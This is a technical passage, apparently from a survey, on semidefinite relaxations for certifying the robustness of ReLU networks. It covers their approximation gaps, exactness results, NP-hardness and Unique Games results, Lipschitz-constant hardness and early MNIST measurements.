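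The problem remains if we replace the threshold with the value of f at the unperturbed input and bound the increase of f from there. The maximum increase is at least 0, as a Lipschitz constant is, but in the example f never increases and the relaxation still allows an increase of ½. The Lipschitz theorem avoids the problem by comparing SDP with the formal global Lipschitz constant instead of the true one. With the third neuron always on, the formal constant on this interval is 1, although f is constant.

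### Measuring the error against the range

A guarantee that survives a change of threshold has to compare differences with differences. Nesterov (1999), in *Global quadratic optimization on the sets with simplex structure*, uses such a measure. A value ψ approximates the maximum with relative accuracy μ if

|maximum − ψ| ≤ μ·(maximum − minimum).

In the example above, suppose the network's smallest output is −30. Its range is then 40, and the relaxation's error of 2 is 5% of the range for every threshold in the table.

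For sign variables and an arbitrary quadratic form, Nesterov proved that

SDP − OPT ≤ (π/2 − 1)·(OPT − SDPmin),

where SDPmin is the relaxation's lower bound on the minimum. The constant is about 0.571. Suppose this theorem applied to the network, with SDPmin = −30, and that the threshold were 10.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The theorem would guarantee an error of at most 0.571 · 40 ≈ 23, so SDP could be as high as 33. The certificate needs an error of at most 0.5, or 1.25% of the range.

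Nesterov's constant of 0.571 does not apply to the certificate, whose guarantee is weaker. It bounds the error, as a fraction of the true range, of the weighted average (2/π)·SDP + (1 − 2/π)·SDPmin. This average never exceeds the true maximum, so it cannot serve as an upper bound. For SDP itself, applying the inequality to the maximum and the minimum together gives an error of up to 1.33 times the true range. Nesterov also uses the diagonal of the objective's matrix to find an average whose error is at most 12/37 of the true range, but this average may lie on either side of the true maximum.

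The theorem does not cover the ReLU equation, and Nesterov warns in his 1999 paper that even a finite relative accuracy may be hard to reach on complicated feasible sets. This relaxation achieves no finite relative accuracy μ on the three-neuron network, because the network's output has a range of 0 and the relaxation's error is ½.

An additive bound that depends on the weights still holds. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) derives one for a convex relaxation of a single hidden layer. If the weighted sum y of a neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the ReLU, and the gap is largest at y = 0, where it is u|l|/(u − l). A neuron with a positive output weight c adds at most c times this gap to the error, while one with a negative output weight adds nothing because the relaxation's lower bound on the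 ReLU is the ReLU itself. Adding the straight lines as constraints to a semidefinite relaxation ensures that its error is no larger than the sum of these contributions.

For the three-neuron network, the sum is ½, which equals the gap. For large networks, the sum is rarely small enough to be useful. For example, it is 25 for 5,000 uncertain neurons with ranges from −1 to 1 and output weights of 0.01. But the bound shrinks in proportion to the size of the input set, so it can fall below the margin for very small perturbations.

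### If the logarithmic bound did hold

Suppose the bound of 2 ln(2m) did apply to the increase of f over its unperturbed value, with one rank-one constraint for each of 10,000 neurons. The SDP value would then be at most 19.8 times the true increase. If the unperturbed output is 10 below the threshold, the bound guarantees a certificate only when the true increase is at most about 0.5. A network whose output never rises by more than 1, keeping nine tenths of its margin, might still not be certified.

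The same factor applies to the size of the perturbation if the output grows in proportion to it. If an image classifier is actually robust when every pixel changes by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of 255 grey levels, the bound would guarantee a certificate for changes of up to 0.005, or about one grey level. A user would learn very little from this guarantee about whether the relaxation is worth running.

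### Exactness for special networks

The relaxation might still be exact for a smaller class that includes useful networks, and several papers prove exactness under extra conditions. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer in the S-procedure form of Fazlyab and colleagues. It gives three cases where the relaxation is exact: one neuron with inputs from an interval, any number of neurons with inputs from a ball, and inputs from a box where each neuron depends only on its own coordinate.

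The result for one neuron assumes that the midpoint of the range of y is not negative. Some such condition is necessary, because if y ranges from −7 to 1, the largest output is 1, but the relaxation gives 4/3 unless one adds the known limit z ≤ 1. The result also covers only the neuron's own output, without an added linear term. For inputs between −1 and 3, the function max(0, x) − ¾x has a maximum of 0.75, but the relaxation gives 0.875. Such terms are common in practice, because every neuron that is always on adds a linear term to the objective.

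The claim for balls is false as stated. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the three-neuron network above is a counterexample. The proof writes the optimal inputs as combinations of the activations, with coefficients that depend on the activations, but then changes the activations while keeping the coefficients fixed. The claim would have been the most useful of the three, since Azuma and colleagues state it for every weight matrix and without further assumptions.

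Biases and negative output weights are not needed for a counterexample. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ be unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart, and let

f(x) = |a₁·x| + |a₂·x| + |a₃·x| for ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The function f(x) = |a₁·x| + |a₂·x| + |a₃·x| is a network of six ReLU neurons, because |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Its maximum is 2, the length of the longest vector ±a₁ ± a₂ ± a₃. The relaxation can replace each |aᵢ·x| by the root mean square of aᵢ·x over a random input. If the input is equally likely to point in any direction, all three root mean squares are 1/√2, which gives 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and no other distribution gives a larger value. This exceeds the true maximum by a factor of √(9/8), the same as in the three-neuron Lipschitz example. The relaxation therefore cannot certify that f stays below 2.1, although the claim is true.

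The third case, in which each neuron depends only on its own input coordinate, is sound but narrow. The problem splits into separate one-neuron problems, each with its own midpoint condition. A fully connected layer does not have this structure, because every neuron depends on every input.

Chiu and colleagues prove a similar result as part of SDP-CROWN, the method that certified the 65,000-neuron classifier in the previous section. They minimize c·z − g·x for the network zᵢ = max(0, xᵢ), i = 1, …, n, over inputs x in a ball of radius ρ around zero. A positive xᵢ contributes |xᵢ|(cᵢ − gᵢ) to the objective, and a negative one contributes |xᵢ|gᵢ. Let mᵢ be the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. The true minimum is then −ρ times the Euclidean length of m, and the relaxation gives the same value.

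The paper also reports a factor of √n improvement over bound propagation, a faster kind of method that passes linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer. This factor is not an approximation ratio, since it does not compare the bound with the true optimum. Bound propagation encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. This replaces the length of m with |m₁| + … + |mₙ|, which can be up to √n times as large. For −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the unit disc, the true minimum and the SDP-CROWN bound with g = (−½, −½) are both −1.41, while bound propagation gives −1.71. Exactness depends on the weight matrix being the identity and on the ball being centred at zero. The six-neuron network has a ball centred at zero but mixes its inputs, and the basic relaxation is not exact there. For other centres and for deeper networks, Chiu and colleagues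 say they cannot analyse the improvement, so they measure it instead.

A more recent result covers some networks whose neurons share inputs. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, define a graph with a node for each uncertain neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. They prove that the relaxation is exact if every neuron has at most one edge and the edges and objective meet further conditions. Their relaxation is larger than the one in this section. Its certificates use polynomials of degree up to four in the variables of each pair, while the S-procedure uses degree two.

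One condition requires that each neuron's private (unshared) inputs can switch it on or off regardless of the shared inputs' values. In a fully connected layer, no neuron has private inputs, and with three or more uncertain neurons, each of them has at least two edges. The theorem therefore does not apply to such layers. It also does not apply to the three-neuron example, where the two uncertain neurons form a single edge but share their only input.

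Zhang's exactness results concern a modified problem, in which an attacker looks for the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the last hidden layer's activations within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. For one neuron, Zhang determines exactly when the relaxation gives the true distance. When ẑ = 1, the relaxation fails to do so if x̂ ≤ 0 and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. For example, if x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.75, the attacker has to move the input to 0.25, a distance of 1.25, but the relaxation gives only 1.146.

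For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves exactness in two cases. In the first, the activations at x̂ are already within ρ of the target ẑ, so the distance is zero. The second requires, among other things, that every coordinate of ẑ be more than 4ρ. Neither covers the usual certification problem, in which the attacker only has to cross the boundary between two classes. The target region is then a half-space, which is the limit of balls whose radius ρ grows without bound as their center ẑ moves away. In this limit the length of ẑ exceeds ρ only by a fixed amount, so no coordinate can be more than 4ρ once ρ is large enough. Zhang reports that the relaxation of the usual problem is often loose in practice. For several hidden layers, Zhang proves exactness only when the distance is zero.

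## Hardness results: whether another efficient relaxation could do better

Each gap instance in the earlier sections shows a gap for one relaxation, and extra constraints close some of these gaps. A hardness-of-approximation theorem applies to all efficient methods, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The proof is a reduction from an NP-complete problem such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true/false variables, each requiring at least one of three given variables or negations to be true. The problem is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together.

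Suppose an efficient procedure turns every formula into a graph. If the answer is yes, some division cuts at least a share c of the graph's edges, and if it is no, every division cuts at most a smaller share s. Let U be any efficiently computable bound with

OPT ≤ U ≤ α·OPT, where α < c/s.

Then U ≥ c if the formula is satisfiable, and U ≤ αs < c if it is not. Comparing U with c therefore tells us which case holds, which no efficient method can do for every formula unless P = NP.

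The argument applies to any efficient method of computing U. This includes the Goemans–Williamson relaxation with triangle inequalities added, relaxations that use polynomials of degree four or any other fixed degree, and methods that are not relaxations. It doesn't cover exponential-time methods, such as trying every division.

Such a theorem also doesn't identify a particular graph on which the bound is loose, because a program could store the right answer for any single graph. If P ≠ NP, every efficient method with a claimed ratio below c/s fails on infinitely many graphs, but these may be very different from the graphs people want to solve. The better constant still holds for the graphs of overlapping discs studied by George and colleagues.

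### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a list of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = cᵢⱼ modulo p,

where p is a prime and each variable takes one of the values 0, …, p − 1. The task is to satisfy as many equations as possible. Max-Cut is the case in which p = 2 and every cᵢⱼ is 1. Subhash Khot's survey *Hardness of Approximation* explains the name: once one variable in an equation has a value, exactly one value of the other satisfies it.

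If all the equations can hold together, we can easily find a solution by guessing the value of one variable in each connected group and following the equations to the others, which takes at most p guesses per group. This method fails when a few equations are wrong and we don't know which. Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem is then hard. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) states the conjecture in this form: for every ε > 0 there is a prime p for which it is NP-hard to decide whether at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold together or at most a fraction ε can.

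Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the unique games conjecture is true, approximating Max-Cut within any ratio below 1.138 is NP-hard. Their reduction replaces each variable of the game with the 2ᵖ corners of a cube with coordinates ±1. Splitting the corners by the sign of their a-th coordinate represents giving the variable the value a. Whenever two equations share a variable, edges join the cubes of the other two variables. The two equations imply a fixed shift between the values of those variables. After the coordinates of one cube are shifted to match, the joined corners typically differ in about 84.5% of their coordinates.

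If an assignment satisfies nearly all equations, dividing each cube by the coordinate that represents its variable's value cuts about 84.5% of the edges. The hard step is to show that a division can cut noticeably more than 74.2% only if a few coordinates strongly influence it in many of the cubes. Picking values at random from these coordinates would then satisfy more than a fraction ε of the equations. This step relies on the Majority Is Stablest theorem, which implies that a division in which no coordinate has much influence can't cut noticeably more edges than a majority vote of all coordinates, which cuts 74.2%. According to Heilman, the theorem's proof replaces the cube with Gaussian space, where Borell proved the corresponding inequality in 1985.

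The shares 0.845 and 0.742 are the same as in Feige and Schechtman's graph on the sphere, and their ratio is again 1.138. This match follows from a general result that Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008. It covers every problem in which each constraint involves a bounded number of variables with finitely many values and the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. For any such problem, his proof turns a gap instance for a basic semidefinite relaxation into a reduction from unique games with essentially the same ratio. If the unique games conjecture holds, extra constraints cannot improve the relaxation's worst-case ratio for any of these problems.

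### The proof of October 2026

OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formalization in the proof-checking language Lean. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes the proof as an efficient reduction from 3-SAT to unique games for any two thresholds 1 − ε and δ. A separate paper in the release proves directly, without unique games, that achieving any ratio below 1.138 for Max-Cut is NP-hard, even on simple graphs whose edges all have weight 1. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz notes that the direct proofs also cover constraint satisfaction problems in general, and that the Unique Games proof uses a completely new code in place of the cube encoding.

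Older papers state the consequences "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture", but the only assumption now needed is P ≠ NP. Heilman's August 2026 paper still gives 17/16 = 1.0625 (written there as 16/17) as the largest ratio below which approximating Max-Cut is NP-hard without the conjecture. The correct figure is now 1.138.

Heilman's own theorems also no longer need the condition they assumed. If the nodes are divided into three groups instead of two, the best ratio an efficient algorithm can achieve is 1.196, which Frieze and Jerrum's semidefinite relaxation already achieved in the 1990s. If each node is assigned a unit vector in three dimensions instead of a sign, the best ratio is 1.046. The Goemans–Williamson relaxation allows unit vectors in any number of dimensions, so it approximates the problem with three-dimensional vectors more closely than the problem with signs.

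### Other objectives over signs

For bilinear objectives, Raghavendra and David Steurer proved in 2009 that if the conjecture holds, achieving any approximation ratio below Grothendieck's constant K_G is NP-hard. The hardness itself is now a theorem too, so any improvement on the semidefinite relaxation would have to be limited to special classes of matrices.

For positive semidefinite objectives, hardness has been proved without the unique games conjecture. Every such objective is a squared length ‖Ax‖², and the largest value of ‖Ax‖ over sign vectors x is the ∞→2 norm of A. Nesterov's theorem gives the relaxation a ratio of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 for this norm. Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket proved in 2015 that achieving any smaller ratio is NP-hard. They did not need the conjecture because the corresponding statement for non-unique games, where several values of one variable may be compatible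 with one value of the other, had long been a theorem.

The constant comes from averaging |a₁t₁ + … + aₖtₖ| over random signs t₁, …, tₖ, where the vector a has length 1. If a has a single nonzero entry, the average is 1. If all its entries are small, the sum is nearly Gaussian and the average is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The reduction uses a vector with one nonzero entry to represent a definite value for a variable. These vectors reach the average of 1 when the game has a good solution. Otherwise, the entries have to be spread out, and the optimum drops by a factor of almost √(π/2).

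For indefinite objectives with a zero diagonal, Khot and O'Donnell turned their gap graphs into a reduction from unique games. The ratio on those graphs can be made arbitrarily large, so no efficient method has a constant ratio for this class unless P = NP.

Sanjeev Arora and co-authors proved in 2005 that the ratio must grow at least like (ln n)^γ for some γ > 0. Their proof assumes that some problems in NP take longer than 2^((ln n)^k) for every fixed k, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A method with a ratio between (ln n)^γ and ln n remains possible.

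| Objective over signs | Ratio of the relaxation | Ratios that are NP-hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, nonnegative weights | 1.138 | all below 1.138 |
| Positive semidefinite form | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | all below π/2 |
| Bilinear form | K_G, 1.773 to 1.780 | all below K_G |
| Zero diagonal, any graph | order ln n | every constant |

### The maximum of a ReLU network

Froese and colleagues prove that the optimal output of a ReLU network with one or more hidden layers is hard to approximate within any finite ratio. They count the output as a layer, so their two-layer network has one hidden layer. They credit the NP-hardness itself to an earlier paper from 2025 and add that the problem stays hard when the network has few inputs.

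Their reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of an input selects a node. For example, take three nodes of different colours with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Each node gets a narrow spike, a function that is 1 when that colour's input equals the node's number and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛. Three ReLU neurons are enough for a spike at a:

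max(0, 8(x − a) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − a)) + max(0, 8(x − a) − 1).

Each edge also gets a spike, which depends on the sum of two inputs. The spike for the edge between nodes 1 and 2 is where the first two inputs add up to 3, and the spikes for the other two edges are at sums of 5 and 6. Edge spikes are twice as wide as node spikes, because an error of up to ⅛ in each of two inputs can change their sum by up to ¼. If all three edges are present, the inputs (1, 2, 4) reach the peaks of all six spikes and the total is 6, but the total never exceeds 5 if an edge is missing.

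Larger graphs need node numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the encoding of an edge between nodes 1 and 4 would also apply to nodes 2 and 3, because both pairs add up to 5. A simple greedy search finds suitable numbers that grow no faster than the cube of the number of nodes.

In general, the largest possible total is T = k + k(k − 1)/2. Subtracting T − 1 through the output bias gives a network whose maximum is 1 if the graph contains the k nodes and at most 0 otherwise. Computing a bound within any finite factor of the true maximum would distinguish these cases and so solve an NP-complete problem. A relaxation with a finite ratio could decide every safety question, and the reduction shows that these questions can be NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

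Froese and colleagues state the theorem for inputs in a polyhedron, and their proof uses a box in which each input runs from 0 to a number M. Dividing the inputs by M and multiplying the first layer's weights by M turns this into a box with side 1, so the theorem also applies to small boxes around an image. This rescaling makes the network's spikes extremely steep, and the proof does not show that networks trained on images contain such spikes.

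Measuring the error relative to the range of the output does not avoid the difficulty. Passing the output g of the network above through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers. The new output is 0 everywhere on the box if the graph lacks the k nodes, and otherwise ranges from 0 to 1. An upper bound with any finite relative accuracy would have to be 0 in the first case and at least 1 in the second.

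With one hidden layer, this particular argument fails, because one can efficiently check whether such a network is zero everywhere. But a lower limit on the relative accuracy follows from the bilinear problem. Let

f(x) = |b₁·x| + … + |bₙ·x| for −1 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1,

which takes two ReLU neurons per term. Each absolute value |bᵢ·x| is the larger of the two numbers ±bᵢ·x, so the maximum of f is the maximum of a bilinear form over signs. The minimum of f is 0. An error of μ times the range therefore means a ratio of 1 + μ, and every ratio below K_G is NP-hard. Since K_G is at least 1.773, no efficient method can guarantee an error below 77% of the range for all networks with one hidden layer. The certificate with a margin of 0.5 in the previous section needed an error of at most 1.25%.

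The same example shows a class of networks with a finite ratio. The bilinear relaxation bounds the maximum of f within a factor of K_G, for any number of terms. The unlimited ratios come from negative output weights and biases, which let large contributions cancel.

### Lipschitz constants

The network with the extra ReLU also shows that the Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate within any factor for networks with two or more hidden layers. If the graph lacks the k nodes, the network's output is constant and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the Lipschitz constant is positive, so a bound within any factor would reveal whether the graph has the k nodes. This holds for any ℓp norm on the input.

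Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard for every p, which Scaman and Virmaux had shown for p = 2. Their reduction adds an input that moves all the spikes at once, so the slopes of the active spikes add up. With three colours, the Lipschitz constant is at least 288 if the three nodes are all joined and at most 280 if they aren't. The ratio of these bounds, about 1.03, gets closer to 1 as k grows, so the reduction does not rule out good approximations.

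Max-Cut gives a stronger bound. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, construct a map with one hidden layer and several outputs whose squared ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, divided by the number of nodes, is almost exactly the size of the maximum cut. They conclude that approximating the Lipschitz constant within a ratio below √(17/16) ≈ 1.031 is NP-hard. Their bound uses the older constant for Max-Cut, and the theorem of October 2026 raises the bound to √1.138 ≈ 1.067.

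The single-output network f(x) = |b₁·x| + … + |bₙ·x| gives a stronger hardness result. Its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector ±b₁ ± … ± bₙ, which is the ∞→2 norm of the matrix with columns bᵢ. By a theorem of Briët, Regev and Saket, approximating this norm within any ratio below 1.253 is NP-hard. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron achieves the ratio 1.253 on such networks, because their formal global Lipschitz constant equals the true one. So unless P = NP, no efficient method has a better worst-case ratio than LipSDP for networks with one hidden layer, positive output weights and no biases.

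Similarly, for ℓ∞ perturbations, the Lipschitz constant of f equals the maximum of f over the box, so the best ratio is K_G, which the bilinear relaxation achieves.

If a network with one hidden layer has negative output weights, its true constant can be far below its formal constant. These theorems do not show whether an efficient method could approximate the true constant within some constant factor.

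### Networks with few inputs

When a network has very few inputs, one can solve all these problems exactly. The hidden neurons of a one-layer network divide the input space into regions on which the output is linear, and n neurons create on the order of nᵈ regions in d dimensions. With 100 neurons and 3 inputs, there are at most 166,751 regions, and a linear program can find the maximum on each. This approach is infeasible for images with 784 pixels.

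A more useful method would take time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, where g can be any function and the power does not depend on d. Complexity theorists call problems with such methods fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. The standard example of a problem thought to have no such method is finding k mutually joined nodes in a graph, and this assumption is written FPT ≠ W[1]. The reduction of Froese and colleagues turns the search for k such nodes into a network with only k inputs, so the same assumption rules out such a method for computing the maximum output.

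Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum or the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. In their proof, the input's digits in a large enough base encode the selected items, and successive layers extract the digits one at a time.

Some problems are easier for convex networks. If all output weights are positive, the output is convex and its minimum can be found efficiently. Froese and colleagues also show that, for convex networks of any depth, the Lipschitz constant can be computed efficiently for ℓ1 perturbations, and in time 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size for ℓ∞ perturbations.

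For the ℓ2 constant, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that exact computation is NP-hard for one hidden layer without biases, even if all output weights are 1 and each neuron has at most nine nonzero integer weights. The problem remains hard for networks with few inputs, unless FPT = W[1]. Their construction represents a choice among several items by the corners of a polygon inscribed in a circle. Each choice has its own group of neurons, which can contribute any point of the polygon to the gradient. Only the corners have the greatest length, so the longest gradient corresponds to one item for each choice. They use further coordinates to check that the choices are consistent.

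The same construction limits how the running time can depend on the accuracy. For any fixed error, such as 1%, some methods run in time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size. But if FPT ≠ W[1], no deterministic method can approximate the constant within a factor of 1 + ε in time g(d) times fixed powers of the network's size and 1/ε.

### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

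Several hardness results for networks used a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n. An OpenAI model disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that even counts the solutions. As Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the version formalized in Lean has a running time of

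2^(O(n(log log n)²/√(log n)))

times a fixed power of the formula's length. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed one day after OpenAI's announcement, also with a Lean formalization.

These running times still exceed every fixed power of n, so they are consistent with P ≠ NP. They are also consistent with the assumption of Arora and co-authors, which only a much faster algorithm would refute. The new algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

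Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, gave the first strong inapproximability result for Lipschitz constants. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), they showed that for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, no efficient method achieves a ratio of order N^(1−c) for any c > 0, where N is the size of the network's description. They reduced from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. The ETH is not needed for this conclusion, because approximating the largest independent set that well is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues cite the result as NP-hardness, and their own theorem rules out efficient approximation within any factor.

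The lower bounds on running times no longer hold. Froese and colleagues had concluded from the ETH that checking the regions one by one is essentially the fastest exact method, because no algorithm could reduce the exponent d by more than a constant factor. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana had derived similar bounds for convex networks. Nobody has found a faster method, but these results no longer rule one out.

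| Result for ReLU networks | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Maximum output, no finite ratio, one or more hidden layers | P ≠ NP |
| Lipschitz constant, no finite ratio, two or more hidden layers | P ≠ NP |
| ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, no ratio below 1.253, one hidden layer with positive output weights | P ≠ NP |
| No exact method in time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Going through the regions is essentially the fastest exact method | ETH, now disproved |

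The ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one reason to believe that assumption. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute FPT ≠ W[1], because faster algorithms of this kind are not known to give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding k mutually joined nodes.

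## Gaps on random problems and trained networks

On large random problems over signs, SDP is typically about 1.31 times OPT, although the worst-case ratio for the same class grows like ln n. Take a symmetric n×n matrix A whose entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and maximize xᵀAx over vectors of n signs. (The diagonal only adds a constant, which is negligible for large n.) This is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of magnets with random interactions. Giorgio Parisi found a formula for the maximum around 1980, and Michel Talagrand proved it in 2006. The formula gives about 1.526 per variable. *Semidefinite Programs on Sparse Random Graphs and their Application to Community Detection* (Montanari and Sen, 2015) showed that the relaxation's value per variable tends to 2. With 10,000 variables, OPT is therefore about 15,300 and SDP about 20,000, while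 the best guarantee from the earlier sections is that the ratio is at most 19.8.

The limit of 2 comes from the eigenvalues of A, which fill the interval from −2 to 2 as n grows. Since X has trace n, Tr(AX) is at most n times the largest eigenvalue, or about 2n. To construct an X that comes close to this limit, let P be the projection onto the span of the eigenvectors for the top 1% of eigenvalues, which lie above 1.87 and average about 1.92. This space is randomly oriented, so every diagonal entry of P is close to 0.01. After a small correction to its diagonal, 100P is feasible for the relaxation and has a value of about 1.92 per variable. Using a smaller share of the eigenvalues brings the value as close to 2 as desired.

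The off-diagonal entries of this X are tiny, so arcsin Xᵢⱼ is almost equal to Xᵢⱼ. Random-hyperplane rounding therefore keeps a fraction 2/π of the relaxation's value, giving signs with a value of about 4/π ≈ 1.27 per variable. This bounds the ratio by π/2 for typical matrices without using Parisi's formula, even though A is indefinite and so Nesterov's theorem doesn't cover it.

### Finding good signs and proving a bound

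In 2018 Andrea Montanari gave an efficient algorithm that finds signs within any fixed percentage of the maximum, under an assumption about Parisi's formula that physicists widely believe. Proving an upper bound seems to be much harder. In *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) showed that if a certain conjecture holds, no efficient method can certify a bound of 2 − ε per variable for typical matrices, for any fixed ε > 0. The largest eigenvalue already certifies 2, so in the limit neither the semidefinite relaxation nor any other efficient certificate would improve on it. For example, no choice of signs reaches 1.7 per variable for a typical large matrix, but if the conjecture holds, no efficient method can prove this.

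The conjecture is that no efficient method can distinguish two kinds of data, each consisting of slightly fewer than n random vectors in n dimensions. In the first kind, the vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors. In the second, they have unusually little variance along one hidden direction, whose coordinates are all ±1/√n. To connect this with certificates, one uses the vectors to build a matrix with the eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix, assigning the lower eigenvalues to the space the vectors span and the top few to the remaining directions. If there is no hidden direction, the result is an ordinary Gaussian random matrix. If there is one, it is almost perpendicular to all the vectors, so it lies almost entirely among the top eigenvectors, and the signs of its coordinates give an objective value of nearly 2 per variable. No valid certificate could go below that value, so a method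 that certified 2 − ε for ordinary matrices would distinguish the two cases.

This conjecture is not known to follow from P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness is about worst-case inputs and the conjecture is about typical ones. The evidence for the conjecture is that no low-degree polynomial in the data can separate the two cases.

In the simulations with lower limits that He and colleagues mention, the ratio OPT/SDP was typically close to 1, although the theorem allows it to reach about 859 for ten constraints in real variables.

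### What an attack can show about the gap

For a trained network, the true optimum is usually unknown. Researchers often replace it with the result of an attack, a search for an input in the allowed set on which the network performs badly. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most raises the wrong class's score and then returns it to the allowed set. Together with the relaxation, this gives four numbers in order:

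attack value ≤ OPT ≤ SDP ≤ computed bound.

The last two differ when the solver stops before finding the best multipliers. The observable difference between the computed bound and the attack value is therefore the sum of the attack's shortfall, the relaxation gap and the solver's error. If this sum is small, the relaxation gap is small too, but a large sum could come from any of the three.

An exact solver removes the first uncertainty by treating each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice and searching the combinations, which can take exponential time. A feasible X whose objective value exceeds a proven upper bound on OPT also shows that the relaxation is loose, even if the exact value of OPT is unknown.

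Experiments often report percentages of images instead of objective values. If the attack fails to break an image and the relaxation fails to certify it, the image is undecided. It may be robust, or a better attack may break it.

### Networks with random weights

When Raghunathan and colleagues introduced the relaxation for networks with several layers in 2018, they compared it with a linear program, the standard tool at the time. The linear program replaces each ReLU with the triangle between its graph and the straight line that joins the ends of its range. In one of their examples, two neurons compute

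z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

for inputs between −1 and 1, and the objective is z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2. The linear program gives 3, because at the input (1, 0) it lets each neuron output 1.5 without regard to the other. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

They also proved that this advantage grows with the size of the network. Suppose a hidden layer has m neurons and d inputs between −1 and 1, with all first-layer weights chosen at random from ±1 and all output weights equal to 1. At x = 0 the linear program allows every neuron an output of d/2, so its bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, so the linear bound is larger by a factor of order √m or √d, whichever is smaller.

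This theorem compares two upper bounds, but a similar calculation also limits the distance to the true maximum. On average over the relaxation's random vector, the ReLU equation requires E[z²] = E[zy], and completing the square gives

E[z] ≤ ½E[y] + ½√E[y²].

Adding this over the m neurons, and using the fact that the largest singular value of the weight matrix is about √m + √d, gives

SDP ≤ 0.5·m√d + 0.9·d√m, approximately, for large m and d.

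Any input with all entries ±1 makes each y behave like a Gaussian with variance d, so the true maximum is at least about 0.4·m√d. It is also at least about 0.8·d√m, which is reached by giving each input coordinate the same sign as the sum of its weights. The ratio SDP/OPT is therefore at most about 2.4 at any width. For m = 500 neurons and d = 784 inputs, the true maximum and the SDP bound both lie between about 14,000 and 22,800, while the linear program's bound is at least 196,000. When m is much larger than d, the ratio SDP/OPT is close to √(π/2) ≈ 1.25.

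A trained classifier is a harder case, because it usually has biases and negative output weights.

### The first measurements on trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 images, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Training penalized the gradient bound from the group's earlier paper in one and the linear program's bound in the other. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on images altered by a PGD attack.

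| Training | Broken by PGD | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, linear | Not certified, gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear program | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attack | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The semidefinite relaxation therefore left 5%, 2% and 9% of the images undecided. These figures are upper limits on how often it failed on a robust image, because some of the undecided images may not be robust. The images it could not certify were closer to being misclassified. After the attack, the right class still led by an average of 1.2 for these images, compared with 4.5 for certified ones. Solving one semidefinite program took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor.

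The linear and gradient bounds worked well mainly on networks trained to keep those bounds small. The semidefinite relaxation did better on all three networks, none of which had been trained with it.

### Why a second layer loosens the relaxation

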